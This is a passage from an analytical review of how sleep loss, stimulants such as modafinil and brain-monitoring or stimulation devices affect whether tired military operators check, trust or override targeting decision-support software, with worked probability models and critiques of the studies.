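Workload is probably the most important difference. The students had about one fault every six or seven minutes and needed less than half a minute to check each diagnosis, so they had time to be careful. The Berlin team thought the students might even have used checking to stay awake, and that the result might hold mainly when people have little else to do. On a list of 1,000 recommendations, three extra seconds each would add 50 minutes. An officer with a full queue would have to make up that time, and might do so by checking less.

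As in 2012, the team had also warned the students to check every diagnosis, which made checking part of the assignment. Students who had stayed up all night for an experiment probably also guessed that it was about tiredness, and may have wanted to show that they could cope. An officer whose commander praises fast approvals is instead encouraged to spend less time checking.

The simple aid in the simulator gave scripted diagnoses that a few readings could prove right or wrong, and nobody was trying to make those readings misleading. In military command, no set of readings can prove whether a building is a command post, and an enemy may be trying to make the evidence misleading.

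Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, on one night, so the experiment cannot show whether people would keep up the effort through a week of night shifts or how they would behave after several wrong diagnoses. Hockey's model suggests that they would eventually tire of the extra effort, since it is unpleasant and limited.

Because the alarm told the students about every fault, the experiment could measure commission errors but not omission errors. Tiredness could easily reduce one and increase the other. A sleepy sentry might check every warning carefully and still miss a drone that set off no warning.

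### Later studies of fatigue and reliance

In a NASA-funded experiment reported in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same life-support simulator to test 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. They kept no one up all night, which separated the effects of the body clock from those of lost sleep. The 5 a.m. group inspected oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, they also took more steps to confirm it than they had taken for a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group checked both to a similar extent.

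This supports the caution prediction for effort, but the effort achieved very little. At the aid's first mistake, only 17% of repair attempts were correct on average, compared with 89% when its advice was right, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Clegg and colleagues write that the extra engagement served the early group well in diagnosis, but this is true only of its thoroughness. Training may explain the contrast with Berlin. Clegg's participants learned the simulator in 30 to 40 minutes, and opening the right reading verifies little if the operator does not know what it should show.

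The same people also did a second job that involved four tasks at once. When the main tracking task was hard, the early group noticed 64% of the red warning lights, compared with 85% for the afternoon group. The red lights had no alarm of their own, so this is some evidence that omission errors do increase.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports the closest test to a decision about force. 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In one task, software marked tanks as enemy targets and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to accept or change the recommendation. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. The software was right 86.7% of the time for half the students and 60% for the rest.

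Students accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as they tired, although Wohleber had expected them to accept more. Their rate of agreement was higher than the software's accuracy at the start and lower by the end. One possible reason is that judging the software's advice takes effort, so people who want to save effort may stop consulting it. Saving effort would then lead to algorithm aversion instead of automation bias.

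A fall in agreement does not always mean a fall in trust, however. Suppose a student ignores the software and judges the tanks alone. If the software is right with probability r and the student with probability a, they will agree in this share of cases:

agreement = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

If a student ignored the software entirely and their own accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, their agreement with the better software would still drop from 79% to 65%, while their agreement with the worse software would drop only from 58% to 54%. Wohleber found the steeper decline with the worse software, so declining accuracy alone is unlikely to explain it. Students seem to have stopped relying on the worse software, and with good reason, since a review of 20 earlier studies had found that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none.

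The students in Wohleber's study were bored rather than short of sleep, and their own ratings of tiredness and disengagement did not predict how often they agreed with the software. Their accuracy on the strike task recovered in the last 15 minutes, probably because they knew they were almost finished. Someone who has missed a night's sleep may not be able to recover like that.

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) reports a small US Army study of 22 soldiers qualified as drone operators. They flew an hour-long simulated mission in the evening, after a duty day of 12 hours or more. Software alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles and was right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. The groups did not differ on the two standard trust questionnaires. But when the researchers divided the operators by how tired they felt,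 the most tired trusted the 90% system most and the 70% system least.

Wilson and colleagues see this as agreeing with the Berlin result, because in both cases tired people seemed more sensitive to the machine's failings. But the two results could have quite different practical implications. In Berlin, tired students still checked an aid that had been right 36 times in a row. If tired drone operators instead rely on a system's general record, they will trust a very accurate aid more, including on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The evidence is too thin to choose between these readings. The 22 operators were split into six groups, an average of fewer than four per group, and they were asked about the system, which doesn't show whether they checked it.

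*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant recent experiment, from the US Naval Health Research Center. Thirty-six active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor searched sonar images four times during more than 24 hours awake. In the first session, while alert, they worked without help. In the other three, software highlighted possible targets, but it missed some real ones and marked some harmless objects.

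When operators used the software, their accuracy held steady as they grew more tired, but they trusted the software less and their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. This loss of self-monitoring has direct consequences because commanders use the operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat. A targeting officer who marked every building "fairly sure" would cause a similar problem, even if she was right as often as before.

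Nobody searched without the software while tired, so Smith and colleagues cannot tell whether the software protected accuracy or practice did. Trust might also have fallen because people had seen more false alarms by the third session, regardless of how much they had slept.

These studies give little support to the idea that tired people simply defer to machines, but they also do not show that tired people are safer reviewers. In the Berlin study, extra checking came with fewer errors. In Clegg's experiment, it made no difference to accuracy, and in Wohleber's, the students gradually relied less on software that could have helped them.

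### When conditions change

Even an officer who checks every recommendation needs to know what to check for. Suppose the enemy starts putting radios in empty houses, so that radio traffic that used to point to command posts now points to decoys. A colleague tells the officer that the last three buildings were empty. If she keeps treating radio traffic as confirmation, she will complete every verification step and still approve the wrong building.

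Researchers at Washington State University (WSU) tested this kind of adjustment. According to WSU's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*, 26 healthy adults lived in a laboratory for six days, and half went without sleep for 62 hours. Participants in both groups saw one number at a time and had less than a second to decide whether to respond. Responding to some numbers won imaginary money, and responding to others lost it. Both groups gradually learned which were which. The researchers then switched the winning and losing numbers without telling the participants.

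Rested people caught on to the rule change within 8 to 16 numbers. After 40 numbers, the sleep-deprived group still had almost no success. They had learned the original rule while tired, so they could learn, but they failed to use their losses to replace that rule when it stopped working.

The officer has been awake for less than a third of 62 hours, so the result probably overstates her problem. But *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* suggests that people start making poorer use of bad outcomes much earlier, after as little as eight hours of sleep deprivation. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* offers a possible mechanism, which is that the tired brain may be worse at linking a choice to its outcome. Tired people also sweat less in response to good or bad outcomes, according to earlier work cited in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity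 during sequential updating*, which suggests that the outcomes affect them less. That paper's own participants slept too little over several nights rather than missing sleep entirely, and they seem to have pursued immediate rewards while neglecting the longer record.

The Berlin experiment could not have detected any of this, because the aid failed only once and gave the students no advice afterward. A tired reviewer might well catch a machine's first mistake but still be slow to conclude that the machine has become unreliable.

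Sleep loss may also do the most damage on tasks where people expect to do well. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task*, people had to change their response when a signal appeared. The timing was made easier when they struggled, which kept errors on the hard trials at their rested level. Sleep deprivation roughly doubled errors on trials where they had been unlikely. A targeting cell that gives its easy cases a minute each should be wary of doing so at the end of a night shift.

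### Judging a target at a glance

Some judgements leave no time to check a second source. A soldier looking at a distant pickup truck may have to combine its shape, its movement and what the people are carrying, and judge it dangerous before being able to say why. Psychologists call this information integration, and contrast it with applying an explicit rule such as "a long tube means a mortar".

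*Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows*, from UT News, describes how Todd Maddox and David Schnyer of the University of Texas tested the effect of sleep loss on 49 West Point cadets. The cadets did a sorting task twice, 24 hours apart. The 28 who slept in between improved from 74% to 78.3% correct, while the 21 who stayed awake fell from 73.1% to 70.7%, a difference of 6.7 percentage points between the two changes. The loss was much larger among cadets who switched from quickly integrating information to applying explicit rules.

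This may help explain why tired students did so well in Berlin. Their task suited explicit rules, since they could open the readings, compare them with the diagnosis and then decide. A tired person who becomes slower and more deliberate could do better at that kind of checking and worse at recognising a tank from its outline. If so, a headquarters could reasonably leave a tired officer to work through a written checklist, but should be more cautious about relying on her judgement of an image.

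*Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making* (2024) points the other way. In its experiment, people had to combine what they already knew with new evidence, much as the officer must weigh last week's imagery against today's intercept. Total sleep deprivation made no significant difference to how they used the two sources, but several nights of short sleep did. Accuracy did not fall in either case. The tasks in the two experiments are different enough that both results could be right, and armies should perhaps worry as much about a month of five-hour nights as about one night without sleep.

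Fatigue can also affect how much reviewers help one another. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports research by Greer and colleagues in which people who had lost more sleep concentrated on their own tasks and were less willing to give up time for teammates. Their teams also overestimated how well they were working together. An analyst might check the building assigned to her thoroughly but not stop to find an old photograph for the officer at the next desk.

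A short sleep only partly solves these problems. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still made more errors, and on the harder task they were still slower to take in the information they needed. They recovered fully after eight hours in bed the next night. A commander who judged the officer's recovery by reaction time alone might therefore return her to reviewing targets a night too early.

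## How stimulants may change confidence and overrides

A commander can test the officer's reactions, but nobody can supervise her all night, so she has to decide for herself when to overrule the software. To do this, she must compare its reliability with her own, which requires self-monitoring, the ability to judge how well one is performing. A stimulant could impair that judgment if it raised her opinion of her work by more than it improved the work. Some experiments suggest that modafinil can do this to tired people.

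### When an operator should override an aid

Suppose the officer and the software each decide whether a building is a command post, and they disagree. There are only two possible answers, so one of them must be right. If the software is right with probability a and the officer with probability h, and their errors are independent, the chance that the software is right when they disagree is:

a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

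If the software is right 90% of the time and the tired officer 70%, they will disagree in 34 of 100 cases on average. The software will be right in 27 of those and the officer in 7. When they disagree, the officer should therefore accept the software's answer, because it has a 79% chance of being right (27 ÷ 34).

If the operator feels fresh and believes she is right 95% of the time, then when she and the software disagree, she will put the chance that the software is right at only 32% and override it. She will be wrong in 79% of those disagreements.

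A colleague who is right 95% of the time might make the opposite mistake and, after sleeping badly, rate himself at 70%. He would then defer to the software whenever they disagree, although it is right in only 32% of those cases.

| Operator (aid is right 90% of the time) | True accuracy | Believed accuracy | Action in a disagreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired, judges herself correctly | 70% | 70% | Follows the aid | 90% |
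| Tired and overconfident | 70% | 95% | Overrides | 70% |
| Sharp, judges himself correctly | 95% | 95% | Overrides | 95% |
| Sharp but underconfident | 95% | 70% | Follows the aid | 90% |

The overconfident officer loses 20 percentage points of accuracy, while her underconfident colleague loses only 5. Each loss is the gap between the operator's true accuracy and the aid's.

Smaller errors of self-judgement may do no harm. The formula gives a result above one half whenever the aid is more accurate than the person, so an officer who is 70% accurate but thinks she is 85% accurate would still follow an aid that is 90% accurate. Overconfidence changes her decision only if she comes to believe she is more accurate than the aid. That takes a large error when the aid is much better than she is, which is also when overriding it does the most harm.

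The model assumes that the officer knows how accurate the software is and that she reaches her own answer independently. If both rely on the same misleading video, they will share some mistakes. When they disagree, she should still side with whichever is more accurate, but no such rule can catch an error they both make.

The model also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that command posts and houses are equally common, and that a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as a missed command post. The officer should approve a strike only if she is more than 91% sure of the target. If the software labels the target a command post and she judges it to be a house, the software has only a 79% chance of being right, so she should refuse or look for more evidence. An override that stops a strike is therefore easier to justify than one that causes a strike. If the software labels the target a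 house and she judges it to be a command post, she would approve the strike only if she believed she was about 99% accurate. If her true accuracy were 70%, she would be wrong in 79% of these cases.

Her 70% accuracy is also an average. Suppose she is 97% accurate in the 40 cases out of 100 that seem clear to her and 52% accurate in the other 60, while the software is 90% accurate in both groups. If she overrides the software only in the clear cases, she will get about 93 out of 100 right, compared with 90 for the software alone. If a drug makes every case seem clear, she will override the software every time and get 70 right. It therefore matters whether a drug affects her confidence in individual answers or only her general opinion of herself.

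Experiments on AI advice support the idea that confidence drives overrides. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that more confident people relied more on their own decisions. When people's confidence matched their accuracy less well, they adopted fewer of the AI's predictions, both correct and wrong, and made more errors. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and Wang, 2024) found that helping people calibrate their self-confidence improved the joint performance of person and AI and made reliance on the AI more rational in some respects.

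### How well tired people judge themselves

We need to know how well people judge their own performance without a drug before we blame a drug for poor self-monitoring. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) assigned 182 healthy people to either a night without sleep or normal sleep. The next day, participants took five short tests three times each and rated their performance after every test.

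The sleep-deprived group rated themselves lower, with about 51% of their ratings at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. They also did slightly worse on most tests, so the group's lower ratings were justified.

Individuals had little insight into their own performance. Sundelin and colleagues checked whether people correctly rated their performance as above or below the median. The sleep-deprived group was right 55% of the time and the rested group 59%, when guessing would give about 50%. The researchers estimated a less than 1% chance that sleep loss reduced this accuracy by 10 percentage points or more. But they acknowledge that the rested group had so little insight that sleep loss could not reduce it much. Some earlier studies found overconfidence in tired people, while others found underconfidence or no change.

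The officer could benefit from even a crude sense that she is performing worse than usual. If her accuracy has fallen, lower confidence in her own judgment makes her more likely to accept good advice. A stimulant that restored her confidence but not her accuracy would remove that protection.

### The evidence on modafinil

The concern began with Baranski and Pigeau (1997), who studied people during 64 hours of mental work without sleep. Participants took 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo, and judged their own performance on a visual task and on difficult mental addition. The placebo group's performance fell considerably, but their self-monitoring was largely unaffected. Participants on modafinil consistently overestimated how well they were doing.

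*Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995) appears to describe the same experiment. It lists 41 military participants, or about 14 per treatment if the groups were equal.

The overconfidence was strongest two to four hours after a dose. If the officer's midnight tablet was modafinil, 3 a.m. falls in the middle of that period. Her body clock is also near its lowest point then. However, she has been awake for 20 hours, not two or three days, and her dose was probably 100 or 200 mg.

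The same laboratory then gave 18 rested adults about 300 mg of modafinil and a placebo on separate occasions (Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*). On two tasks, participants stated their confidence in each answer, and it matched their accuracy well with either treatment. On four tasks, they also judged their overall performance, and they tended slightly toward overconfidence on modafinil, but this effect was not statistically significant.

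This is mildly reassuring about overrides, because the officer decides about one building at a time. Her opinion of her overall performance matters more when she decides whether to work another two hours at the desk. But a trial with 18 people could miss a moderate effect on either judgement.

In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, Gurtman, Broadbear and Redman (2008) tested sixteen volunteers who stayed awake overnight on two occasions. The volunteers took 300 mg of modafinil or a placebo at 2.30 or 3.30 a.m. and drove a simulator two hours later. Modafinil helped them keep to their lane, but it helped less with speed control, reacting to a second task and staying on the road. They also thought they had driven better with the drug, and on short trips they may have been overconfident. This might be because steady steering can easily make a driver feel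 that everything is going well.

A larger trial found no effect on confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Modafinil enhances cognitive, but not emotional conflict processing*, gave 72 healthy men either 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The men then judged 200 times which of two circles contained more dots, and rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 6. Modafinil improved their ability to tell the circles apart but did not change the measures based on confidence. In Dolan (2020), *Neuroscience study indicates the narcolepsy drug modafinil enhances cognitive control*, Li says this suggests that the drug does more than promote self-confidence or motivation.

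The men probably did this task about three hours after taking the drug, so timing is unlikely to explain why they showed no overconfidence. But they had slept normally and taken a smaller dose than the 1997 participants. In the 2004 trial, rested people took the larger dose and showed only a slight tendency toward overconfidence. This suggests that sleep loss matters more than dose, but the trials differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

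### The Belgian student pilots

The most recent of these trials, by Van Cutsem and colleagues, tested a normal military dose in 11 tired student pilots. The pilots also predicted their performance before each reaction-time test and rated it afterwards, marking their answers on a line from "poorly" to "extremely well".

When pilots took a placebo, slower reactions went with lower ratings of their own performance. The correlation with reaction time was −0.35 for predictions and −0.47 for ratings after the test, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. With modafinil, neither correlation was significant. The researchers conclude that the pilots judged themselves less accurately on the drug and overestimated their performance.

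A narrower spread of reaction times could explain much of this. On placebo, the average reaction time rose from 326 milliseconds at 10 a.m. to 383 at 4 a.m., and differences between pilots grew. With modafinil, the average never rose above 338. A pilot on modafinil therefore had to detect much smaller changes in his performance. Van Cutsem and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Between 2 and 6 a.m., the standard deviation of reaction times was 59 to 75 milliseconds on placebo and 37 to 41 with modafinil. Combining the published figures for all ten sessions gives about 60 milliseconds on placebo and 36 with modafinil. If only this spread had shrunk and the pilots' insight had stayed the same, the usual statistical correction gives correlations of about −0.22 and −0.31 instead of −0.35 and −0.47.

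With 110 tests, a correlation must reach roughly 0.19 in either direction to be statistically significant, and repeated tests on the same 11 people provide less information than tests on 110 different people would. The trial could easily have missed a correlation of −0.22 and might have missed one of −0.31. The narrower spread may therefore explain all of the apparent loss of insight, though this explanation fits the predictions better than the ratings after the test.

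A missing correlation also doesn't show that the pilots overestimated their performance. They rated themselves higher after the test when they had taken modafinil, but they had also reacted faster. Nobody can say which point on the rating line is correct for a reaction time of 338 milliseconds, or whether a pilot placed his mark too high. Sundelin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people's rankings. To measure overconfidence directly, researchers would have to ask people how likely they are to be right and then count how often they are.

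All 11 pilots also correctly identified the session in which they had taken modafinil. The researchers had told them the placebo was slow-release caffeine so that they would expect some benefit from both treatments. However, expecting more from modafinil could still have raised their ratings.

Other results from the trial give better reasons not to rely on how alert a person feels. Modafinil affected how sleepy pilots felt much less consistently than it affected their reaction times (scores of 0.19 and 0.90). At 4 p.m. the next day, when the pilots had been free to nap since the morning, they felt sleepier after modafinil than after placebo but still reacted faster, which is the opposite of overconfidence.

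The pilots also said they were unfit to fly in 7% of tests on modafinil and 15% on placebo, a difference just short of statistical significance. They did not fly a test mission on the drug, so the trial can't show whether this extra confidence was justified.

### Dextroamphetamine

In Baranski and Pigeau's experiment, people on dextroamphetamine judged their own performance very accurately throughout the 64 hours. Because this was a direct comparison under the same conditions, it is the best available evidence that overconfidence does not simply result from a stimulant making a tired person feel awake.

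Giving the officer dextroamphetamine for this reason would be premature. The comparison seems to rest on about 14 people per drug, and she needs more than accurate self-monitoring. Bowman and colleagues found that dextroamphetamine made rested people search for solutions less systematically. An operator on the drug could estimate quite accurately that she is right 70% of the time and still have been right more often without it.

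Brain chemistry does not clearly explain the difference either. In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance* (2017), participants judged the direction of movement and reported their confidence. A drug that blocks noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, made their confidence match their accuracy better, while a drug that blocks dopamine made no difference. A stimulant that increases noradrenaline could therefore make self-monitoring worse. But only modafinil caused overconfidence in 1997, although Bowman and colleagues describe both modafinil and dextroamphetamine as acting on noradrenaline and dopamine.

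### A gene linked to better checking

One experiment links this brain chemistry to decision aids more directly. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) studied a gene for an enzyme that turns dopamine into noradrenaline. People with low enzyme activity are thought to have more dopamine relative to noradrenaline in the brain's outer layer. From 795 people, the researchers selected 50 with gene variants linked to low activity and 50 with those linked to high activity.

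Participants looked at a map showing three enemy units, friendly forces and a headquarters. They had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the artillery unit that should engage it. An aid recommended a pair, and participants could click a button to see the distances they needed to check the recommendation. They first did 50 trials without the aid, then 50 in which it was always right, and then 200 in which it was right 80% of the time. The researchers told them only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

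| Measure | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Correct when the 80% aid was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Correct when the 80% aid was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Correct overall with the 80% aid | 89.9% | 87.6% |

On the 40 trials where the aid was wrong, participants in the low-activity group made about five errors each, compared with about ten in the high-activity group. The low-activity group also checked more than twice as often when the aid was wrong, and decided faster.

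The extra checking occurred only when the advice was wrong, and both groups checked equally rarely when it was right. Participants could not know whether the advice was wrong before they checked, so the low-activity group must have noticed something odd on the map. They may have been better at recognizing when to be suspicious, rather than more diligent in general. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that the low-activity group could update information in working memory faster, which would leave more time to consider the advice, but the researchers did not test working memory.

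The results also show that the override model leaves out the new information an operator gains by verifying a recommendation. Participants working alone were right about 83% of the time and the aid 80%, but together they were right 88 to 90% of the time. An operator who verifies doesn't have to decide based on whether they or the aid is usually more accurate.

The experiment does not show that a drug which increases dopamine would make people better at catching the aid's mistakes, because nobody took a drug. The gene variants are thought to shift the balance between dopamine and noradrenaline throughout life, whereas a stimulant increases both for some hours. More dopamine is also not always better. Parasuraman and colleagues cite research on monkeys in which the effect on working memory depended on the dose, so a drug might help someone with low dopamine and harm someone who already has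 enough.

Selecting people with extreme combinations of variants probably made the difference between the groups larger than it would be among ordinary recruits. Parasuraman and colleagues want the result replicated in larger studies before anyone uses it to select operators. Van Cutsem and colleagues tested four of their pilots for variants of another dopamine-related gene, and the pattern of who benefited from modafinil contradicted what they expected from earlier work, though with only four pilots this could easily be chance.

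### What a stimulant might do to checking

A stimulant might restore the officer's ability to check the software's output. If she can hold last week's imagery in mind while reading today's intercept, she will notice more of the software's mistakes. This is plausible, since stimulants restore simple alertness. But Killgore, Kahn-Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Sustaining executive functions during sleep deprivation*, consider it unclear whether stimulants also restore planning and decision-making.

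The drug might instead remove the caution that some tired people show. In the 2011 Berlin experiment, students followed a wrong diagnosis less often after a night awake than during the day, apparently because they took more care. If they took more care because they felt impaired, a drug that made them feel normal could have made them less careful.

In the earlier numerical example of Hockey's model, the tired officer kept checking only because she had become warier of the software. If a drug fully restored her, she would lose that wariness but keep checking, because each check would take less effort and be more likely to reveal a mistake. If the drug removed only her wariness, she would stop checking.

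A stimulant could also encourage overrides by raising her confidence beyond her accuracy. She would then make fewer commission errors, because she would stick to her own answer when the software was wrong. This would look like an improvement in a study that counted only commission errors, even if she were rejecting far more good advice than bad.

| Main effect of the stimulant on a tired operator | Checking | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
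|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the ability to check | Finds more mistakes | Less often | Less often |
| Removes caution | Less often | More often | Little change |
| Raises confidence beyond accuracy | Probably less often | Less often | More often |

These effects could occur together, and their balance may well differ between people. Someone whose confidence rises on the drug but whose accuracy hardly changes would be the most likely to override good advice.

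### The missing trial

None of these studies gave people a stimulant and a decision aid together. The table lists what a trial combining them would have to measure, and most of the methods for doing so already exist.

Researchers could train about 40 intelligence analysts on a realistic targeting task and test each one on several nights, at least a week apart. After 17 hours awake, the analysts would take modafinil, dextroamphetamine, caffeine or a placebo, and start work three hours later. The study would include caffeine because, as Van Cutsem and colleagues point out, a tired person on duty can almost always get some. A further session after a full night's sleep would show whether a drug had restored an analyst to her rested level.

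The analysts would work alone on some cases, to measure their accuracy without the software. On others, they would give a first answer and state how likely it was to be right, then see the software's recommendation, check whatever they liked and decide. Comparing their first and final answers would separate a real override from a case where the analyst agreed all along. But committing to an answer first probably makes people rely less on an aid, so in a third set of cases the analysts should see the recommendation immediately, as the officer does. After some checks, the researchers should also ask what the evidence showed, since an analyst can open an image without taking it in.

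The hardest choice is how often the software should be wrong. If each person sees only one mistake, as in Berlin, the researchers would need about 200 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in commission errors from 10% to 20%, or 800 people for four treatments. If 40 analysts each see 400 recommendations a night, of which 5% are wrong, each treatment yields 800 responses to wrong advice. Those responses provide less information than single responses from 800 people would, and after the first few mistakes the analysts may become more careful than they would be at work.

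Bowman and colleagues gave their participants standard tests of reaction time, memory and planning. Neither the scores nor the drugs' effects on them predicted how the drugs would change a person's performance on the harder problem, so a simple reaction-time test could not replace this trial.

Armed forces could collect some of the evidence sooner. Van Cutsem and colleagues recommend that people try modafinil in a baseline test before using it at work, and raise the possibility of training them to monitor themselves while on it. A commander could add 100 old targets with known answers to that test and ask the officer how sure she is of each answer. If her confidence averages 95% but she gets only 70 right, they will both know that she is overconfident on the drug before she has to decide whether to overrule the software on a real target.

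## Neurotechnology that monitors, stimulates or links operators

*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), divides devices into those that sense brain activity, those that stimulate it, and those that connect the brain to a machine. A test before the shift can show a commander that a drug makes the officer overconfident, but it cannot show how she is doing at 3 a.m., whereas a sensor on her head might. A device that stimulates her brain could try to make her more alert, and one that connects it to the software could carry her decision there without a keyboard.

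| Function | Signal in | Processing | Output | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Brain activity, eye movements, heart rate | Software estimates drowsiness or workload | A warning, or a change in who does the work | The software misjudges the operator's state |
| Stimulation | Electric current or magnetic pulses | The brain responds, differently in different people | A change in alertness or skill | Nothing improves, or another ability gets worse |
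| Brain-computer interface | Brain activity | Software matches the signal to a command | An instruction to a machine | The machine does something the operator did not intend |

### Monitoring

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some slow rhythms grow stronger as people become drowsy. Software can estimate an officer's alertness every few seconds by comparing her signal with recordings made when she was alert and when she was tired. If she appears tired, the software could warn her, alert her commander, pass some of her tasks to a colleague or let the decision aid handle more of them.

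Mantellassi and Madziwa suggest that continuous monitoring could detect fading attention before performance drops. They caution that the brain-imaging methods are still expensive and hard to carry. Simpler EEG headbands are already sold to help people focus or meditate, but a headband that is useful for meditation may not be accurate enough for judging who is fit to approve a strike.

Brain monitors are probably less accurate in a headquarters than in a laboratory. Researchers usually compare clearly different states, such as an easy task and a very hard one, in people who sit still. An officer at work talks, turns her head and clenches her jaw, and the electrical signals from her muscles can swamp those from her brain. Brain signals also differ between people and from day to day, so the software may need new examples of her signals each week. These monitors have barely been used outside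 the laboratory, so little is known about how often they would be wrong with a working staff.

Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms if the officer were rarely impaired:

share of alarms that are right = s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of checks at which she is impaired, s is the share of those the monitor catches, and f is the share of normal checks it wrongly flags. Suppose the monitor checks her 72 times, once every ten minutes for 12 hours, and she is impaired at four of those checks. If it catches 90% of lapses and wrongly flags 10% of normal checks, it will raise about ten alarms, and only 35% will be right. If she were impaired half the time, 90% of its alarms would be right. The same monitor is therefore much more useful at the end of a sleepless night than at the start of an ordinary shift.

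### What a false reading changes

If the monitor only gives warnings, the officer can dismiss a false one, but after enough false alarms she may dismiss a true one as well. If the software acts on the reading by itself, a false alarm takes targets away from an officer fit to check them and leaves more of the decision to the machine.

An officer who has noticed something odd in last week's imagery will slow down and concentrate, and a workload monitor may classify her effort as overload just when her attention is most needed. The tired students in the 2011 Berlin experiment reported more effort but made fewer commission errors, so a system that relieved people whenever they were working hard might have removed some of the best checkers.

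If the monitor misses a lapse, by contrast, the officer keeps her authority while barely awake, and her commander sees a normal reading. Whoever sets the alarm threshold therefore partly controls when the human role shrinks, and may be an engineer who has never worked in a targeting cell. Even an accurate reading of the officer's alertness may give the commander no information about her judgement.

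It seems safer to call in a second person when an alarm goes off than to give the machine more to do. False alarms take up staff time, but the number of people checking targets does not fall.

### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation, the method researchers have tested most with military personnel, passes a weak, steady current between electrodes, at least one of them on the scalp. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* gives the usual range as 1 to 2 milliamps for up to 30 minutes. In the simple account, brain cells near the positive electrode (anode) fire more readily and those near the negative electrode (cathode) fire less readily. Van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues (2025), in *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance*, cite newer research that found far more complicated changes. Related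 methods use alternating current or stimulate the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck or ear.

Magnetic stimulation uses a coil near the head to induce small currents in the brain. According to *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement*, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, was paying for work on this method by 2002 as part of an effort to counter sleep loss. A group at Columbia University improved working memory in sleep-deprived people. This result is directly relevant to the officer, who has to remember an old image while reading a new intercept. But DARPA had funded several groups, so one success justifies repeating the experiment more than buying the equipment.

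Early results with direct current were encouraging. *Enhancement of object detection with transcranial direct current stimulation* (Coffman, Trumbo and Clark, 2012) cites the same researchers' earlier finding that it helped people learn to spot signs of hidden threats in a virtual environment. *Sensing, assessing, and augmenting threat detection* describes a similar task with short video scenes, in which a civilian might have a weapon tucked into the back of his belt. A review of 34 studies from 2008 to 2018 found some benefit in 26 of them.

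Van der Groen and colleagues, who include British, American and Australian defence scientists, reviewed 11 later trials that used military personnel or military tasks. The table shows six of these.

| Participants | Number | Method | Task | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military personnel | 16 | Direct current | Four tasks at once | Better |
| Iranian military aviators | 12 | Direct current | Visual search and sustained attention | Better |
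| Military and civilian volunteers, US | 74 | Direct current | Learning to find objects | None |
| Australian soldiers | 98 | Direct current | Threat detection | None |
| Chinese Air Force Medical University | 29 | Direct current | Vigilance and holding back a response | None |
| US Air Force personnel | 40 | Vagus nerve | Vigilance, memory and multitasking | Mixed |

(The review's own table counts 98 people in the Australian trial, but its text says 74.)

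The only clear gains from direct current came from the two smallest trials, and van der Groen and colleagues rate the Iranian one as having a high risk of bias. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface* appears to describe the multitasking trial and reports that people who received the current did about 30% better. The analysis compared eight people with eight others. Groups that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.5 standard deviations, so a significant result from such a trial probably overestimates the benefit.

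By the same reasoning, the Australian result does not prove that stimulation is useless. With about 33 people in each of its three groups, the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as caffeine's on vigilance and reaction speed in tired troops (0.73 standard deviations), but it would usually have missed an effect of 0.3. If direct current helps soldiers find threats, the benefit is probably smaller than that of caffeine, which is also easier to provide.

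Van der Groen and colleagues found no reliable effect on vigilance. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the Chinese trial, in which volunteers received 30 minutes of real or sham current and then did about five hours of monotonous tests. Their brain signals changed, but their performance did not. Two other trials included a vigilance test, but their published results gave brain scans without the test scores. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* lists several positive studies and a substantial number that found no effect, so the evidence is mixed.

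### Side effects on other abilities

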